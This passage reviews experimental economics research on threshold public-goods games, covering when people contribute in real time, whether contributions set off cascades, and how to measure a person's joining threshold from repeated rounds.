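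Bolle's estimates suggest that a group can contain several types of player. In his experiments, groups of four played simultaneous games that needed one, two, three or four contributors. He estimated that 10 to 20 per cent of players always contributed and about 5 per cent never did. Most of the rest behaved as if they wanted an efficient outcome that was also fair, and a smaller share as if they put efficiency first.

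### What an early contribution might mean

A player who puts 100 tokens into an empty account may be sending a signal, setting an example, being generous, feeling impatient or making a mistake.

A first donor to a charity may know something about it that others don't. In the Munich game the payoffs were public, so a first contribution could not reveal anything about the value of the good. It could only reduce the number of contributions still needed from five to four and show that at least one person was willing to pay. That might be enough to make the others more hopeful about reaching the threshold.

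A player may also go first to set an example for others to reciprocate. Ambrus and Pathak (2010), in *Cooperation over finite horizons*, show that in repeated public-goods games, selfish players can gain by contributing early if other players return contributions in kind. This works even when everyone knows which players are selfish and which reciprocate. The incentive shrinks as the game nears its end because others have less time to reciprocate.

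Generosity explains why someone would pay, but it explains less well why they would pay early. A generous player could wait for four contributions and then make the fifth, which helps the group just as much with no risk of waste. Going early makes sense if it encourages others to contribute, or if the player wants to spare somebody else the cost.

Impatience clearly matters in Bilodeau and Slivinski's model, where the crying baby keeps everyone awake until someone gets up. In a laboratory that pays only after the round ends, contributing early doesn't bring the money any sooner, so an early contributor may just dislike waiting. Someone who has misread the rules might also contribute at any count, but should do so less often with practice. Such mistakes can be hard to distinguish from altruism. Bolle describes his constant contributors as people who either overestimate their own importance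 or are extremely altruistic.

A single early contribution is consistent with all of these explanations, so an experimenter has to vary the game to tell them apart. Hiding the count from players removes the reason to signal or set an example, but leaves generosity, impatience and error. Raising the benefit to the others but not to the contributor should affect generous players but not selfish, impatient ones. Of the five explanations, only influence on the others makes going first rational for someone who cares only about tokens and has plenty of time.

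### Holding back as a commitment

In the Munich game, keeping the tokens for a while proves nothing, but it can prove something when the rules limit how fast people can give. Hilbe and colleagues studied this in the collective-risk game, where a group that misses its target may lose the money its members have kept.

Suppose each player has 40 tokens, can give at most four in each of ten rounds, and would need to give 20 to cover a fair share of the target. A player who gives nothing in the first five rounds can give at most 20 in the last five. The others then can't count on this player to give more than a fair share if they give less than theirs. Backward induction leads every player who wants to reach the target to give nothing in the first five rounds and four tokens in each of the last five.

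Schelling had proposed nearly the opposite in 1960. If two parties split a large contribution into small consecutive ones, he wrote, "each can try the other's good faith for a small price." Kurzban, McCabe and colleagues (2001), in *Incremental Commitment and Reciprocity in a Real-Time Public Goods Game*, found some laboratory evidence that letting players commit in small steps can increase contributions. Players in Munich could not test each other's good faith this way because their choice was all or nothing.

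Hilbe and colleagues simulated populations in which higher-earning strategies spread and new ones appeared by mutation, without assuming that players are rational enough for either plan. In the simplest version, two players could each give half of their endowment in each of two rounds, and the target equaled one player's full endowment. When the risk of losing everything was below one half, giving nothing prevailed because a fair share cost more than the expected loss. Above one half, populations more often evolved to reach the target with two rounds than with one.

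At intermediate risks, most players contributed in the first round. They did well because some of the others were conditional cooperators, who gave in the second round only if their partner had given in the first. At higher risks, players shifted their contributions to the second round. When failure meant certain loss, contributions were twice as likely to come in the second round as in the first.

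In larger groups, each simulated player had a separate threshold for each round, measured in total contributions so far, and gave one amount if the group had reached it and another if it hadn't. At a level of risk where pairs almost always reached their target, groups of twelve typically failed. More rounds narrowed this gap, though some groups failed even with twelve rounds and a near-certain loss if they missed the target. Contributions in the last round were close to the maximum, but a base level of early giving always remained.

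The early rounds helped even though players contributed little in them. Hilbe and colleagues explain that early contributions got populations out of the state in which nobody gave, by bringing in conditional cooperators. Once cooperation was established, players learned to delay, and early giving became rarer, because others could exploit a late contributor less easily.

Players in the simulations lost nothing by delaying, which favours waiting. People also delayed in Milinski and colleagues' 2008 experiment with the same kind of game, but less than the simulated players did. Those subjects played only once, and Hilbe and colleagues suspect they would have waited longer with practice.

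## What do people do when they can join at any moment?

A player who cares only about tokens can usually wait until just before a round ends without losing any. The Oxford and Munich experiments show what people do when they can wait.

### The Oxford and Munich experiments

| | Oxford | Munich |
|---|---|---|
| People | 186 | 360 |
| Group size | 7 to 10 | 8 |
| Rounds per person | 28, of which 7 to 14 showed how many others had contributed | 10, either all with live information or all without |
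| Tokens per round | 10 | 100 |
| Possible contributions | any number of tokens | all or nothing |
| Target | 60% of the most the group could give | 5 or 7 contributors |
| Length of a round | 50 seconds, plus 5 if anyone acted in the last 5 | 60 to 90 seconds, ending at random |
| Payment | one round, chosen at random | one round, chosen at random |

Each Oxford round came with a description of a local public good for the group to support. Margetts and colleagues asked players afterwards how important they found these causes, since someone might go first only when they like the cause. In Munich every round was the same game with a new group, so the topic could not affect the order in which people contributed.

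Oxford players could choose how much to give. In a group of eight, the most common size, five people could supply the 48 tokens needed by giving almost everything they had, or all eight could give six each. Giving one token secured a place in the joining order just as giving ten did, so the first person to join could give much less than in Munich, where joining first always meant giving the full 100 tokens.

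Some of the Oxford rounds showed players how many others had contributed. Margetts and colleagues used only those rounds to study joining order, because players in the other rounds could not tell whether they were first or fifth. After the last round, players answered questionnaires about their personality and their social value orientation, a measure of how much weight a person gives to other people's payoffs.

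Schüssler and colleagues ran 15 sessions of 24 people, most of them students, in Munich in September and October 2015. Each session had three groups of eight, which were reshuffled at random after every round. Any two players in a session therefore shared a group in about three of the ten rounds, without knowing it. Players couldn't build a reputation, but they could learn how people in their session tended to behave.

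Each session began only after all 24 people had correctly answered four questions about the rules, so confusion is unlikely to explain many of the early contributions. The players did not know that there would be ten rounds. At 100 tokens to the euro, a contribution risked one euro if the experimenters later picked that round for payment. The players then made choices that measured their social value orientation and attitude to risk, and filled in a personality questionnaire.

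The Munich experiment had four versions, which differed in the target (five or seven) and in whether players saw the others' decisions as they happened. Players who couldn't see those decisions could still choose when to contribute. The version with a target of five and live information had 144 people, and the other three had 72 each.

Both teams tried to stop players from waiting until the last second to contribute. In Oxford, a contribution near the end gave the others five more seconds to respond. In Munich, players saw a clock for the first 60 seconds, and after that the round was equally likely to stop at any second up to 90.

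### When people contributed

Margetts and colleagues reported the order in which people joined but not how long they took, so the evidence on that comes from the Munich experiment. When players there could not see one another, they made almost all of their contributions within the first 20 seconds. They had nothing to wait for, and 20 seconds is probably about as long as they needed to decide and click.

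When players had live information, they contributed throughout the round, with peaks at the start and at around 60 seconds. Schüssler and colleagues assigned players to the versions at random, so the live information appears to have caused the delay. The difference was statistically significant with a target of five (p = 0.02) and borderline with a target of seven (p = 0.05).

With two peaks so far apart, the mean of 24.5 seconds (apparently for the groups with live information) describes a typical player poorly. The standard deviation of 23.3 seconds is large; if contributions were spread evenly over the first minute, it would be only about 17 seconds. If 65 per cent of contributions came at second 5 and the rest at second 60, the mean would be about 24 seconds and the standard deviation about 26.

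The second peak makes sense given the rules. Before second 60 the round could not end, so a player who hoped that others would contribute could wait without risk. After that, each further second of waiting risked the round ending too soon. Suppose four of the five necessary contributions have been made at second 60, and a player is deciding whether to make the fifth now or a second later. If nobody else contributes, there is a one in 30 chance that the round ends first and the player gets 100 tokens instead of 437.5. If somebody else does contribute, the player saves 100 tokens. For someone who cares only about tokens, waiting the extra second is better if the chance of somebody else contributing during it is more than about one in ten. By second 80 the risk has grown, and that chance would have to be one in four.

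The random ending therefore seems to have moved the deadline without removing it. It also made the deadline less strict, because the other players usually had some time to respond to a contribution at second 60, whereas they have none after a contribution in the last instant of a fixed round.

The first peak is harder to explain by self-interest, because these players could have waited up to a minute without penalty. Some may have hoped to encourage the others, but players also contributed early in the groups without live information, where they couldn't encourage anyone. Some of the early contributors in the groups with live information had probably already decided to pay and saw no reason to wait.

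Raising the target from five to seven made no detectable difference to timing (p = 0.80 with live information and 0.51 without). Theory gives no clear prediction. With a target of seven, only one of the eight players can keep their tokens without causing the group to miss the target, so waiting to free-ride is less promising. But an early contributor depends on six other people instead of four, which makes it more tempting to wait and see what others do. The two effects may have cancelled out, or players may have paid little attention to either.

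### Stopping at the target

In the Munich groups with live information, players made 1,510 contributions, and 84 (about 5.5 per cent) came after the screen showed that the group had met its target. Of these, 56 came more than a second later. The other 28 were probably from people who were already about to click.

The figure of 5.5 per cent understates how willing people were to contribute late, because most of the 1,510 contributors joined before the target was met and never faced this choice. Judging by the groups' success rates, about 540 players had not yet contributed when their group reached its target, and roughly 15 per cent of them then did. That is still a small minority, which favours the version of the threshold model in which most people have an upper threshold as well as a lower one.

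Players seem to have partly learned not to contribute more than was needed. In the first round every group met its target, but very few had exactly the required number of contributors. With a target of five and live information, the average number of contributors was high for the first three rounds and then settled at around five. A few players still contributed after the target was met, and Schüssler and colleagues suggest that some people dislike ending up better off than those who paid.

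### Is it a cascade?

Schüssler and colleagues predicted a cascade and took the wide spread of contribution times as support for it. A cascade requires contributions to be spread out over time, but people who ignore each other can also produce that pattern. If eight people each picked a random second in advance and never looked at the screen, their contributions would still arrive one by one. The first person would have a count at joining of zero, the fifth would have a count of four, and the record of the round would look just like a cascade in which each person waited for the one before.

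This can't fully explain the Munich results, because people with live information contributed at clearly different times from those without it. But people can react to others in more than one way. One player might join because others have, as in a cascade. Another might wait to see whether the others reach the target without them, and contribute near second 60 if they haven't. For this second player, each contribution by someone else is a reason to keep waiting. Both kinds of player contribute later when they have live information, and the peak at 60 seconds fits the second kind at least as well as the first.

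To tell them apart, one would check whether a contribution made another more likely in the next few seconds, compared with groups that had the same count at the same point in the round but no recent contribution. Schüssler and colleagues did not report such a comparison, so the Munich timing results show that people respond to live information, but not that contributions set off further contributions.

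*Cycles of Conditional Cooperation in a Real-Time Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* describes a more direct test, in which 144 students in Jena played in fixed groups of four for four rounds of three minutes each. Two members of each group had 15 units of money per round and the other two had 5. They could contribute one unit at a time and could not take any back, and every unit in the common pot paid half a unit to each member. The game had no provision point. In half of the groups, members saw each other's contributions immediately, and in the other half they saw them only when the round was over.

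Players contributed in small steps, and the order of those steps is evidence of whether they were waiting for each other. Suppose players 1 and 2 each give five units. If they alternate (1, 2, 1, 2 and so on), each may be waiting for the other before giving again. If player 1 gives all five units before player 2 gives any, they are not taking turns. The test measures how much the players alternate and compares the result with thousands of randomly generated orders in which each player gives the same total as in the actual game. This comparison accounts for the fact that players who give more appear more often in the sequence.

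With live information, players alternated more than in over 99 per cent of the 30,000 random versions. In single rounds, the alternation was statistically significant in 21 per cent of cases for the two richer members and 28 per cent for the two poorer ones, compared with the 5 per cent expected by chance. So some people do wait for others and then respond, although in most rounds the test could not distinguish this from chance.

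The order of contributions was not random in the groups without live information either. Players in these groups alternated less than in every random version, because some were faster or more patient than others and so gave their units at different times. People who can't see each other can therefore fall into a regular order just because they work at different speeds. In Munich, differences in speed could explain who went first among the early contributors, but probably not the peak at 60 seconds, since players without live information had nearly all finished by second 20.

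### A small-scale cascade in Arizona

Kurzban and colleagues found clearer signs that people's contributions encouraged others to contribute. In their second experiment, 100 students at the University of Arizona played in fixed groups of five for ten rounds of 90 seconds. Each student had 50 tokens per round. Every token in the group account paid a third of a token to each of the five members, so a contributor lost two thirds of a token for each one contributed, while the group as a whole gained. Again there was no provision point.

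In one version of the game, players could raise their contributions but not lower them, and the screen showed only the lowest contribution in the group. If all five players had only matched that minimum, it would never have risen, so someone had to go above it. In three of the five groups that played this version, players kept their contributions about one token above the minimum and raised them as it rose. Going first risked little, because a player who added one token that nobody matched lost only two thirds of a token. By the later rounds, these three groups were contributing between 60 and 100 per cent of their tokens.

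The other two groups ended below 10 per cent. If one person refuses to contribute, the lowest figure stays at zero, and everyone waiting for it to rise keeps waiting. In one of the failed groups, a player who contributed nothing in seven of the ten rounds wrote in the questionnaire that this was the dominant strategy, meaning the one that pays best whatever the others do. A gap in Granovetter's crowd creates the same weakness, but here a single holdout can stop everybody. A Munich group with a target of five could still succeed if three of its members refused to contribute.

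Kurzban and colleagues also compared final contributions with the information on players' screens. When the screen showed the lowest contribution, the other players gave about one more token for each additional token the lowest contributor gave. When it showed the highest contribution, the increase was only about half a token. The first result is partly arithmetic, because nobody can give less than the lowest contributor. The gradual rise in contributions within a round is better evidence that players were responding to one another.

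### Contributions that players can take back

Contributing first is riskier when contributions are final, but it is also more convincing to the other players. If players can withdraw their tokens at any time, a high count on the screen may be a poor guide to the final total.

Kurzban and colleagues trace the real-time protocol to an experiment that Dorsey published in 1992. Dorsey found that letting people revise their contributions during a round increased provision when the group had a provision point and players could only raise their contributions. Dorsey also found an increase when the first contributions brought a high return.

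In their first experiment, Kurzban and colleagues had 50 students play under the same payoffs as above, with everybody's current contribution visible. Players in half of the groups could only increase their contributions, and players in the other half could also reduce them. Average contributions over all ten rounds did not differ significantly between the two conditions (p = 0.27). But contributions fell from round to round in the groups that could reduce them and held fairly steady in the groups that could not. Some players who could withdraw tokens left many in the group account until the last few seconds, then hurriedly took them out. They had apparently been trying to get the others to contribute.

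Goren, Kurzban and Rapoport (2003), in *Social loafing vs. social enhancement*, studied real-time contributions that were final. A year later, the same researchers let players withdraw their contributions. Their game was closer to the Munich one because each player contributed everything or nothing and the group either got the good or did not. However, the players were not all in the same position. Even when they could withdraw, people contributed considerably more than they usually do when everyone must choose at once, and contributions did not decline when the game was repeated. Making contributions final raised them significantly further.

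For someone deciding whether to contribute first, then, the added credibility seems to outweigh the extra risk, at least on average. The Munich results are also easier to interpret because contributions were final. If players could have withdrawn, anyone who saw four contributions would have had to guess how many were bluffs.

### Longer rounds, fixed deadlines and newer experiments

In *Continuous Time and Communication in a Public-Goods Experiment*, groups of four made decisions over ten minutes, either at any moment or only at ten set times. Being able to act at any moment made less difference than it does in simpler social dilemmas, and many groups appear to have had trouble coordinating.

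Fixed deadlines seem to divide people much as the Munich rules did. In *Don't Wait! How Timing Affects Coordination of Crowdfunding Donations*, Solomon, Ma and Wash simulated a crowdfunding site where projects had to raise their money by a deadline. Some people donated early and others waited until the last second.

In a more recent threshold experiment, *Should Star Performers Lead or Anchor Their Teams?*, Corazzini, Cotton and Longo (2025) have group members contribute in sequence and study whether the group does better when a member who can give far more than the rest contributes early or late. This question did not arise in Munich because everyone had the same 100 tokens.

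In *Threshold Public Good Games with Temporal Contribution Dynamics* (2025), Wicker ran a collective-risk game with 300 participants to represent cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. The game lasts several rounds, and early contributions can count for more than later ones of the same size, as early emissions cuts do for the climate. This gives players a reason to contribute early that was missing in the Munich experiment, where a contribution at second 5 was worth as much to the group as one at second 60.

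*Avatar Exposure and Strategic Coordination in Virtual Reality* (2026) turns a threshold game for two players into a recycling task. Neither player can reach the target alone, so any effort by one is wasted if the other does nothing. Researchers can use a pair to test whether one person waits for the other, but they need a larger group to study a cascade.

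## How can one person's threshold be measured from repeated rounds?

A joining threshold is a disposition, so an experimenter cannot observe it directly. Granovetter compared it to a demand schedule, which lists how much a shopper would buy at every possible price. Shops charge only a few of those prices, and a single round likewise shows what a player does at only a few of the possible counts of earlier contributors.

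He proposed measuring a person's threshold as the number of others who had acted first. If a villager adopts an innovation after 12 others have, her threshold is 12. He called this a "tautological procedure", because explaining her adoption by that threshold would only restate when she adopted. To explain the thresholds themselves, he suggested using regression to relate them to people's backgrounds, attitudes and social positions. The resulting equations could then predict thresholds, and so turnout, in villages that the innovation had not yet reached, as Dozier had already tried to do for family planning in Korea. Repeated rounds can also avoid this circularity, because an experimenter can estimate a player's threshold from some rounds and check whether it predicts what the player does in the others.

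### The measures in use

For each round in which a Munich player contributed, Schüssler and colleagues recorded the player's threshold as the number of others who had already contributed, from 0 to 7. Each player had up to ten of these values. They analysed the values with an ordered probit, a regression that uses only their order, so the step from 0 to 1 need not be the same size as the step from 3 to 4.

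Margetts and colleagues summarised each Oxford player's joining ranks in four ways. The minimum rank is the earliest place the player took. The median and mean ranks describe the player's usual place. The fourth measure, which they called propensity to start, is the share of rounds in which the player went first.

These measures give different impressions of the same 186 people. Just over half had a minimum rank of 1, meaning they went first at least once, but most of them did so in only one or two rounds. The most common median rank was 3, which corresponds to a threshold of two.

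The minimum rank is the easiest to misread, because it can fall but never rise as someone plays more rounds. If chance alone set the order in a group of eight where everyone contributed, a player would have a 61 per cent chance of going first at least once in seven rounds and an 85 per cent chance in 14. Those were the fewest and the most rounds that any Oxford player had with social information. A minimum rank of 1 is therefore weak evidence of a threshold of zero. The share of rounds a player starts doesn't have this problem, but it is zero for both someone who always joins second and someone who never joins.

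### Where the errors come from

People join one at a time even when they ignore one another, so eight people who are all willing to go first produce the same counts at joining as eight people whose thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 7. Berry, Cameron and colleagues (2017), in *The Opacity Problem in Social Contagion*, found a similar effect in simulated social networks. They gave everyone except a few initial adopters the same threshold, 20 per cent of a person's contacts, but the counts at joining suggested thresholds spread almost evenly across the whole range. About a tenth of people appeared to need all of their contacts to join first.

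This happens because the number of people who joined before someone is only an upper limit on that person's threshold. The smallest example in Berry and colleagues has three friends, one with a threshold of zero and two with a threshold of one. Once the first has joined, the other two are both ready, but one acts before the other. Whichever is slower joins with two friends already in, so a researcher would record that person's threshold as two instead of one.

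To set a lower limit on someone's threshold, we need a time when they saw the count and did not join. If they saw a count of a without joining, then joined at their next look, when the count was b, their threshold is between a + 1 and b, inclusive. This gives an exact threshold only if the count rose by one between the two looks. Even with a live screen, players can miss counts because they look away, and they take time to decide and click. For example, the Munich contributions that came within a second of the group meeting its target were probably responses to an earlier count.

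A player who keeps their tokens in a round has no count at joining. If the count stopped at three, the round shows only that the player's threshold was probably above three. Statisticians call this observation censored. Schüssler and colleagues left these cases out of their analysis of joining order, which covers 1,510 of the 2,160 decisions by players with live information. Two of the 216 players never contributed, so the analysis excludes them entirely.

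Leaving out rounds in which a player doesn't contribute makes people look more willing to contribute than they are. A player who goes first once and keeps the tokens in the other nine rounds gets the same average as one who goes first in all ten, because both averages count zero earlier contributors. Cautious players also have more rounds left out than eager ones, because they contribute only when many others do.

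Judging by the groups' success rates, the group met its target without the player in about 460 of the 650 missing rounds. The player may have had a threshold of six, or may have been about to contribute when the fifth contribution made that unnecessary. When these rounds are put back into the data, each one therefore shows only that the player held back at the counts they had time to see before the group met its target.

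A player's place in the joining order also depends on who else is in the group. Suppose three of the eight players have a threshold of zero and are equally quick. Each goes first in only a third of rounds, and their average count at joining is 1. In a group with no other starters, the same person's average would be 0. A starter who is slow with the mouse may never go first. Reshuffling the groups after every round evens out these differences over time, but a Munich player only ever met the other 23 people in the session, so the same person would tend to have higher counts in a session of eager players than in one of hesitant players.

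Oxford groups also varied in size. The fifth person to join does so after four of the six others in a group of seven, but after four of the nine others in a group of ten. To compare ranks across these groups, a researcher has to decide whether players respond to the number of others who have joined or to the share who have.

Players also learn, as the early fall in the number of Munich contributors suggests, so the same disposition could produce different counts in round two and round nine. Schüssler and colleagues included a separate adjustment for each of the ten rounds in their regressions. These adjustments remove changes that all players share, but not a change in a single player, such as one who went first in round three, lost 100 tokens and never went first again.

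Deadlines cause a different error. A player might see a count of two for 50 seconds without contributing, then contribute at second 59 with the count still at two. The count at joining is two, the same as for someone who contributed as soon as the count reached two. But no fixed threshold explains both waiting and joining at the same count, so the player more likely joined because the deadline was near.

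### Four rounds for one player

Suppose Clara plays four rounds under the Munich rules, with a target of five. The count starts at zero each round. She has time to see every count except in round 3, when three people click almost at once.

| Round | What Clara does | Count at joining | Possible thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Joins at zero | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Holds back at zero and one, joins at two | 2 | 2 |
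| 3 | Holds back at zero, sees the count jump to three, joins | 3 | 1, 2 or 3 |
| 4 | Holds back at zero and one, where the count stops | none | 2 or more |

In round 1, Clara contributed when no one else had. In each of the next three rounds, she saw that no one had contributed yet and waited. A threshold of two fits those last three rounds, but no single threshold fits all four.

On average, 1.67 others had already joined when she did. This average leaves out round 4 and treats the count of three in round 3 as her exact threshold, though she might have joined at one or two if she had seen those counts. Her minimum rank of 1 would make her a starter, although she started only a quarter of her rounds. Her median rank of 3 would give her a threshold of two.

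A hazard model can use all four rounds. For each count, it estimates the chance that a player who has not yet joined will join at that count. Each count Clara saw becomes one observation, whether or not she joined, which gives eight observations instead of three.

| Count on the screen | Times Clara saw it | Times she joined | Share | Chance from the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 25% | 14% |
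| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0% | 40% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 73% |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 92% |

The last column comes from Macy and Evtushenko's S-shaped curve, with the threshold T and the number of earlier contributors both counted in people instead of per cent. Clara's eight choices are most likely if T is about 1.3 and m, the sharpness of her response, is about 1.4. Round 1 no longer conflicts with the other rounds, because the curve allows her a small chance of joining when no one has contributed yet.

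If Clara plays four more rounds like round 4, in which the count stops at one and she stays out, her average count at joining remains 1.67, because she joins in none of them. The hazard model includes these rounds, so T rises from 1.3 to 1.8, and her estimated chance of joining at a count of one falls from 40 per cent to 20 per cent.

However, eight observations are very few. With the original four rounds, the standard error of T is about 0.7, and the evidence that Clara responds to the count at all is weak (p ≈ 0.09). An experimenter with ten rounds per person would probably fit all the players together, assuming that their thresholds come from a common distribution. This makes the estimates less variable but pulls each one towards the average, which is a drawback if the aim is to find unusual people.

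Another way to handle conflicting rounds is to assume that each player has a fixed rule and sometimes departs from it by mistake. Anwar and Georgalos (2024), in *Position Uncertainty in a Sequential Public Goods Game*, fitted such a model to an experiment in which groups of four contributed in turn. They estimated that participants departed from their rules in about 11 to 18 per cent of decisions. A threshold of two fits seven of Clara's eight observations, more than any other threshold, if her contribution in round 1 was a mistake. The S-shaped curve gives a lower threshold because it counts that early contribution as evidence of some willingness to start. Four rounds are too few to tell which estimate is right.

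The table also counts each number on the screen once, however long it stayed there. A player with a 2 per cent chance of joining each second has a 33 per cent chance of having joined after 20 seconds, and a 70 per cent chance after 60. A fuller hazard model therefore estimates the chance of joining in each second, which can depend on the count, the time elapsed, the number of rounds already played, and whether the group has met its target. This accounts for learning and deadlines in the same model as the threshold.

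The count and the elapsed time rise together within a round, so separating their effects requires several rounds in which the same count appears at different times. Suppose a player always clicks at around second 30, whether the count is one or four. In the model, elapsed time would then account for the clicks, whereas averaging the counts would give this player a threshold of two or three.

### Overestimated thresholds in social networks

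Researchers who study real social networks usually don't know when people looked at what their friends were doing, so they often use the number of friends who had already joined when a person joined as that person's threshold. To measure the resulting error, Berry and colleagues simulated networks of 1,000 people and assigned each person a threshold. Using the number at joining produced errors 3.1 to 8.1 times as large as those of a regression fitted to the true thresholds.

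The problem was worse in denser networks. When people had 12 contacts on average, about 721 joined, and the record showed the exact threshold for 113 of them. With 20 contacts, 983 joined, but the record showed the exact threshold for only 13, because several contacts usually joined between one observation and the next.

These few exact cases can still be useful. Berry and colleagues used only those people to fit a regression of thresholds on a personal trait, then predicted everyone else's threshold from it. This cut the errors to between 1.15 and 1.35 times the baseline. The simulation suited the method well because its thresholds depended on that trait through a simple formula.

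The same team then studied how 50 hashtags spread among 3.2 million Twitter users, assuming that people looked at Twitter whenever they posted. Among first uses that came after at least one contact had used the hashtag, 21 per cent had an uncertain threshold. The figure was 9 per cent for people who joined after one contact and 34 per cent for those who joined after two. For 19 of the hashtags, people seemed more likely to adopt the hashtag after a second contact had used it than after the first if the researchers took the top of each person's interval, but less likely if they took the bottom.

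Berry and Cameron prove in *A new method to reduce overestimation of thresholds with observational network data* that in virtually all contagion processes on complex networks, some people's thresholds cannot be measured correctly, even if researchers observe every step. Fink, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) report in *Investigating the Observability of Complex Contagion in Empirical Social Networks* that measured thresholds are biased both when one contact can be enough to pass on a behaviour and when people need several.

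A person may also act after a friend without having been influenced by them, because friends tend to resemble one another and hear the same news. Ogburn (2017), in *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data*, warns that methods for estimating contagion in a single social network rely on assumptions that are likely, and sometimes certain, to be false. Laboratory experiments avoid part of this problem by forming groups at random, although all players in a group still watch the same clock.

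Tran and Zheleva (2022) propose a newer estimator in *Heterogeneous Peer Effects in the Linear Threshold Model*. They train a model that uses a person's traits and the share of their contacts who have adopted a behaviour to predict whether that person will adopt it too. For each possible threshold, they estimate how much more likely the person is to adopt above it than below it, and they choose the threshold with the largest difference.

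Clara, for example, joined both times she saw a count of two or more and one of the six times she saw a lower count, a difference of 83 percentage points. The difference is smaller if the dividing line is at one (25 points) or three (71 points), so her threshold under the rule is two.

In synthetic networks, where Tran and Zheleva knew the true thresholds, their best version generally made smaller errors than a regression on the count at joining. With real data, they could only test whether the estimated thresholds predicted who would adopt next. This kind of test keeps Granovetter's procedure from being tautological. For tweets about cannabis, the overlap between predicted and actual adopters was 0.78 with their best version and 0.37 with the regression, where 1 is a perfect match.

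But this method gives the same threshold to any two people with the same recorded traits, because each person adopts only once and the model has to learn from others like them. Repeated rounds help because the same person makes the choice several times.

### Controlling the count, or asking people

An experimenter can avoid many of these errors by controlling the contribution count a player sees. Scripted co-players could stop at three contributions in one round and make none in another, so the player's measured threshold would not depend on how quick or willing the others were. Berry and colleagues point out that controlling the number of active contacts shown to each person avoids the opacity problem altogether.

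Rasooly and Rozzi (2023), in *Masks, cameras and social pressure*, did something similar in field experiments by randomly varying the share of people taking a particular action. If 30 per cent of people act when a fifth of those around them do, and 45 per cent act when two fifths do, then about 15 per cent have a tipping point between a fifth and two fifths. Rasooly and Rozzi found that tipping points varied widely, and that a substantial share of people did the same thing whatever others were doing.

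This approach recovers the distribution of thresholds, Granovetter's F, but doesn't measure any one person's threshold. Measuring that would require the same person to face many different counts. Using computer programs as the other players also creates a practical problem, because experimental economists generally avoid deceiving participants, and someone who knows the other players are programs has less reason to be generous to them.

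With the strategy method, researchers collect a whole set of answers from one person at once by asking in advance what they would do in every possible situation. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, used it with 44 students in Zurich. Each member of a four-person group had 20 tokens, and every token put in the common project paid 0.4 tokens to each member. There was no provision point. Students first chose a contribution without knowing the others' choices. They then filled in a 21-row table, stating how much they would give if the other three gave an average of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 20 tokens.

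Both answers counted because a die roll determined which member of each group would contribute according to their table. The other three contributed the amounts they had first chosen. Half of the students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. About 30 per cent entered zero in every row. Another 14 per cent roughly matched the others up to an average of 10 tokens, then gave less as the average rose further.

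A version for the Munich game would need only eight rows, one for each number of other contributors from 0 to 7. In each row, the player would say whether they would contribute. The first "yes" would be the joining threshold. A return to "no" further down would show an upper threshold, which joining ranks cannot reveal. How fast players act would not affect their answers, and someone who never contributes would be as easy to measure as anyone else.

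However, such a table would miss one of the main reasons for going first, which is to encourage others to contribute. In the design that Fischbacher and colleagues used, the person whose table counts in effect decides last, so their contribution cannot encourage anyone else. A Munich player who starts in order to bring others in might therefore honestly answer "no" in the row for zero. The table measures how people respond to contributions others have already decided on, whereas a player in a real-time round also considers what others may do next.

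Anwar and Georgalos avoided this problem by using the strategy method in a game with a real order of moves. Their 96 participants, most of them students at Lancaster University, played ten rounds in changing groups of four. Each player gave all or none of 10 tokens, and the experimenters tripled the total and divided it equally. Before learning what earlier players had done, players stated whether they would contribute for each number of contributions they might see from the one or two people before them. Since others often moved later, an early contribution could still influence someone.

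In one version, players saw how many of the previous two people had contributed, and those in the last two places did not know which of the two they held. Across all positions, players contributed 45 per cent of the time when they saw no contributions, 78 per cent when they saw one and 82 per cent when they saw two. The 45 per cent figure combines a rate of 63 per cent among players in the first two places with a rate of about 28 per cent among those in the last two, who knew that two people had just refused.

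A count of zero can mean that nobody has had a chance to contribute yet, or that people have had the chance and declined. In a real-time round, the count is usually still zero after 2 seconds, but a zero after 50 seconds is much more discouraging. A player who contributes at a count of zero after 2 seconds but not after 50 may have consistent preferences, even though a single joining threshold cannot describe them.

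People may also fill in a table differently from how they act in a live round. Anwar and Georgalos cite earlier comparisons that found no statistical difference between the two kinds of response. But a table gives people time to think about every case, while a player watching a live count may act on impulse.

The cheapest option is a survey question, such as how many others would have to sign a petition before the respondent would. The Zurich students filled in the contribution table again in a questionnaire after the experiment, with no money at stake, and gave almost the same answers as in the paid version. This is encouraging, though they had completed the paid version shortly before and may have remembered what they wrote.

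*Eliciting Thresholds for Interdependent Behavior* describes a way to ask such questions with a reward attached, and tests it on support for affirmative action among more than 5,000 American adults. Thresholds differed substantially from person to person. They also shifted after federal support for affirmative action changed, even though people's beliefs and perceived benefits stayed the same.

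## Are the same people early every time?

A player who goes first in one round may usually go first, or may just have been quick that time. To tell the two apart, Margetts and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of each Oxford player's joining rank over the 7 to 14 rounds with social information. A low standard deviation means the player joined at a similar place in the order each time.

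| Player's mean joining rank | Average standard deviation of the player's ranks |
|---|---|
| Up to 4 | 1.67 |
| Between 4 and 6 | 2.28 |
| Above 6 | 1.80 |

The researchers concluded that a few people consistently join early and a few consistently join late, while people in the middle vary more. Most players who ever went first did so in only one or two rounds.

### What random order would look like

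Margetts and colleagues did not compare these figures with chance, so the calculations that follow are not theirs. Suppose that all eight members of a group contribute in every round, in random order. Each player is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 8, and the standard deviation of those ranks is

√((8² − 1) / 12) ≈ 2.29.

That is almost exactly the middle group's figure, so the average player in the middle varied about as much as someone assigned a place at random each time.

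The lower standard deviations at the two ends are weaker evidence of consistency than they look, because they partly follow from the means. A rank cannot go below 1 or above 8, so a player whose average is close to either end has little room to vary. Someone with a mean rank of 1.5 over ten rounds must have gone first at least five times, and their standard deviation can't exceed 1.58 (nine first places and one sixth). A player with a mean of 4.5 could have a standard deviation as high as 3.69, by going first five times and last five times.

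A standard deviation of 1.67 also doesn't mean that a player takes nearly the same place each time. A player who is equally likely to come anywhere from first to sixth has a mean rank of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 1.71. That player would fall into the early group and be about as consistent as its average member.

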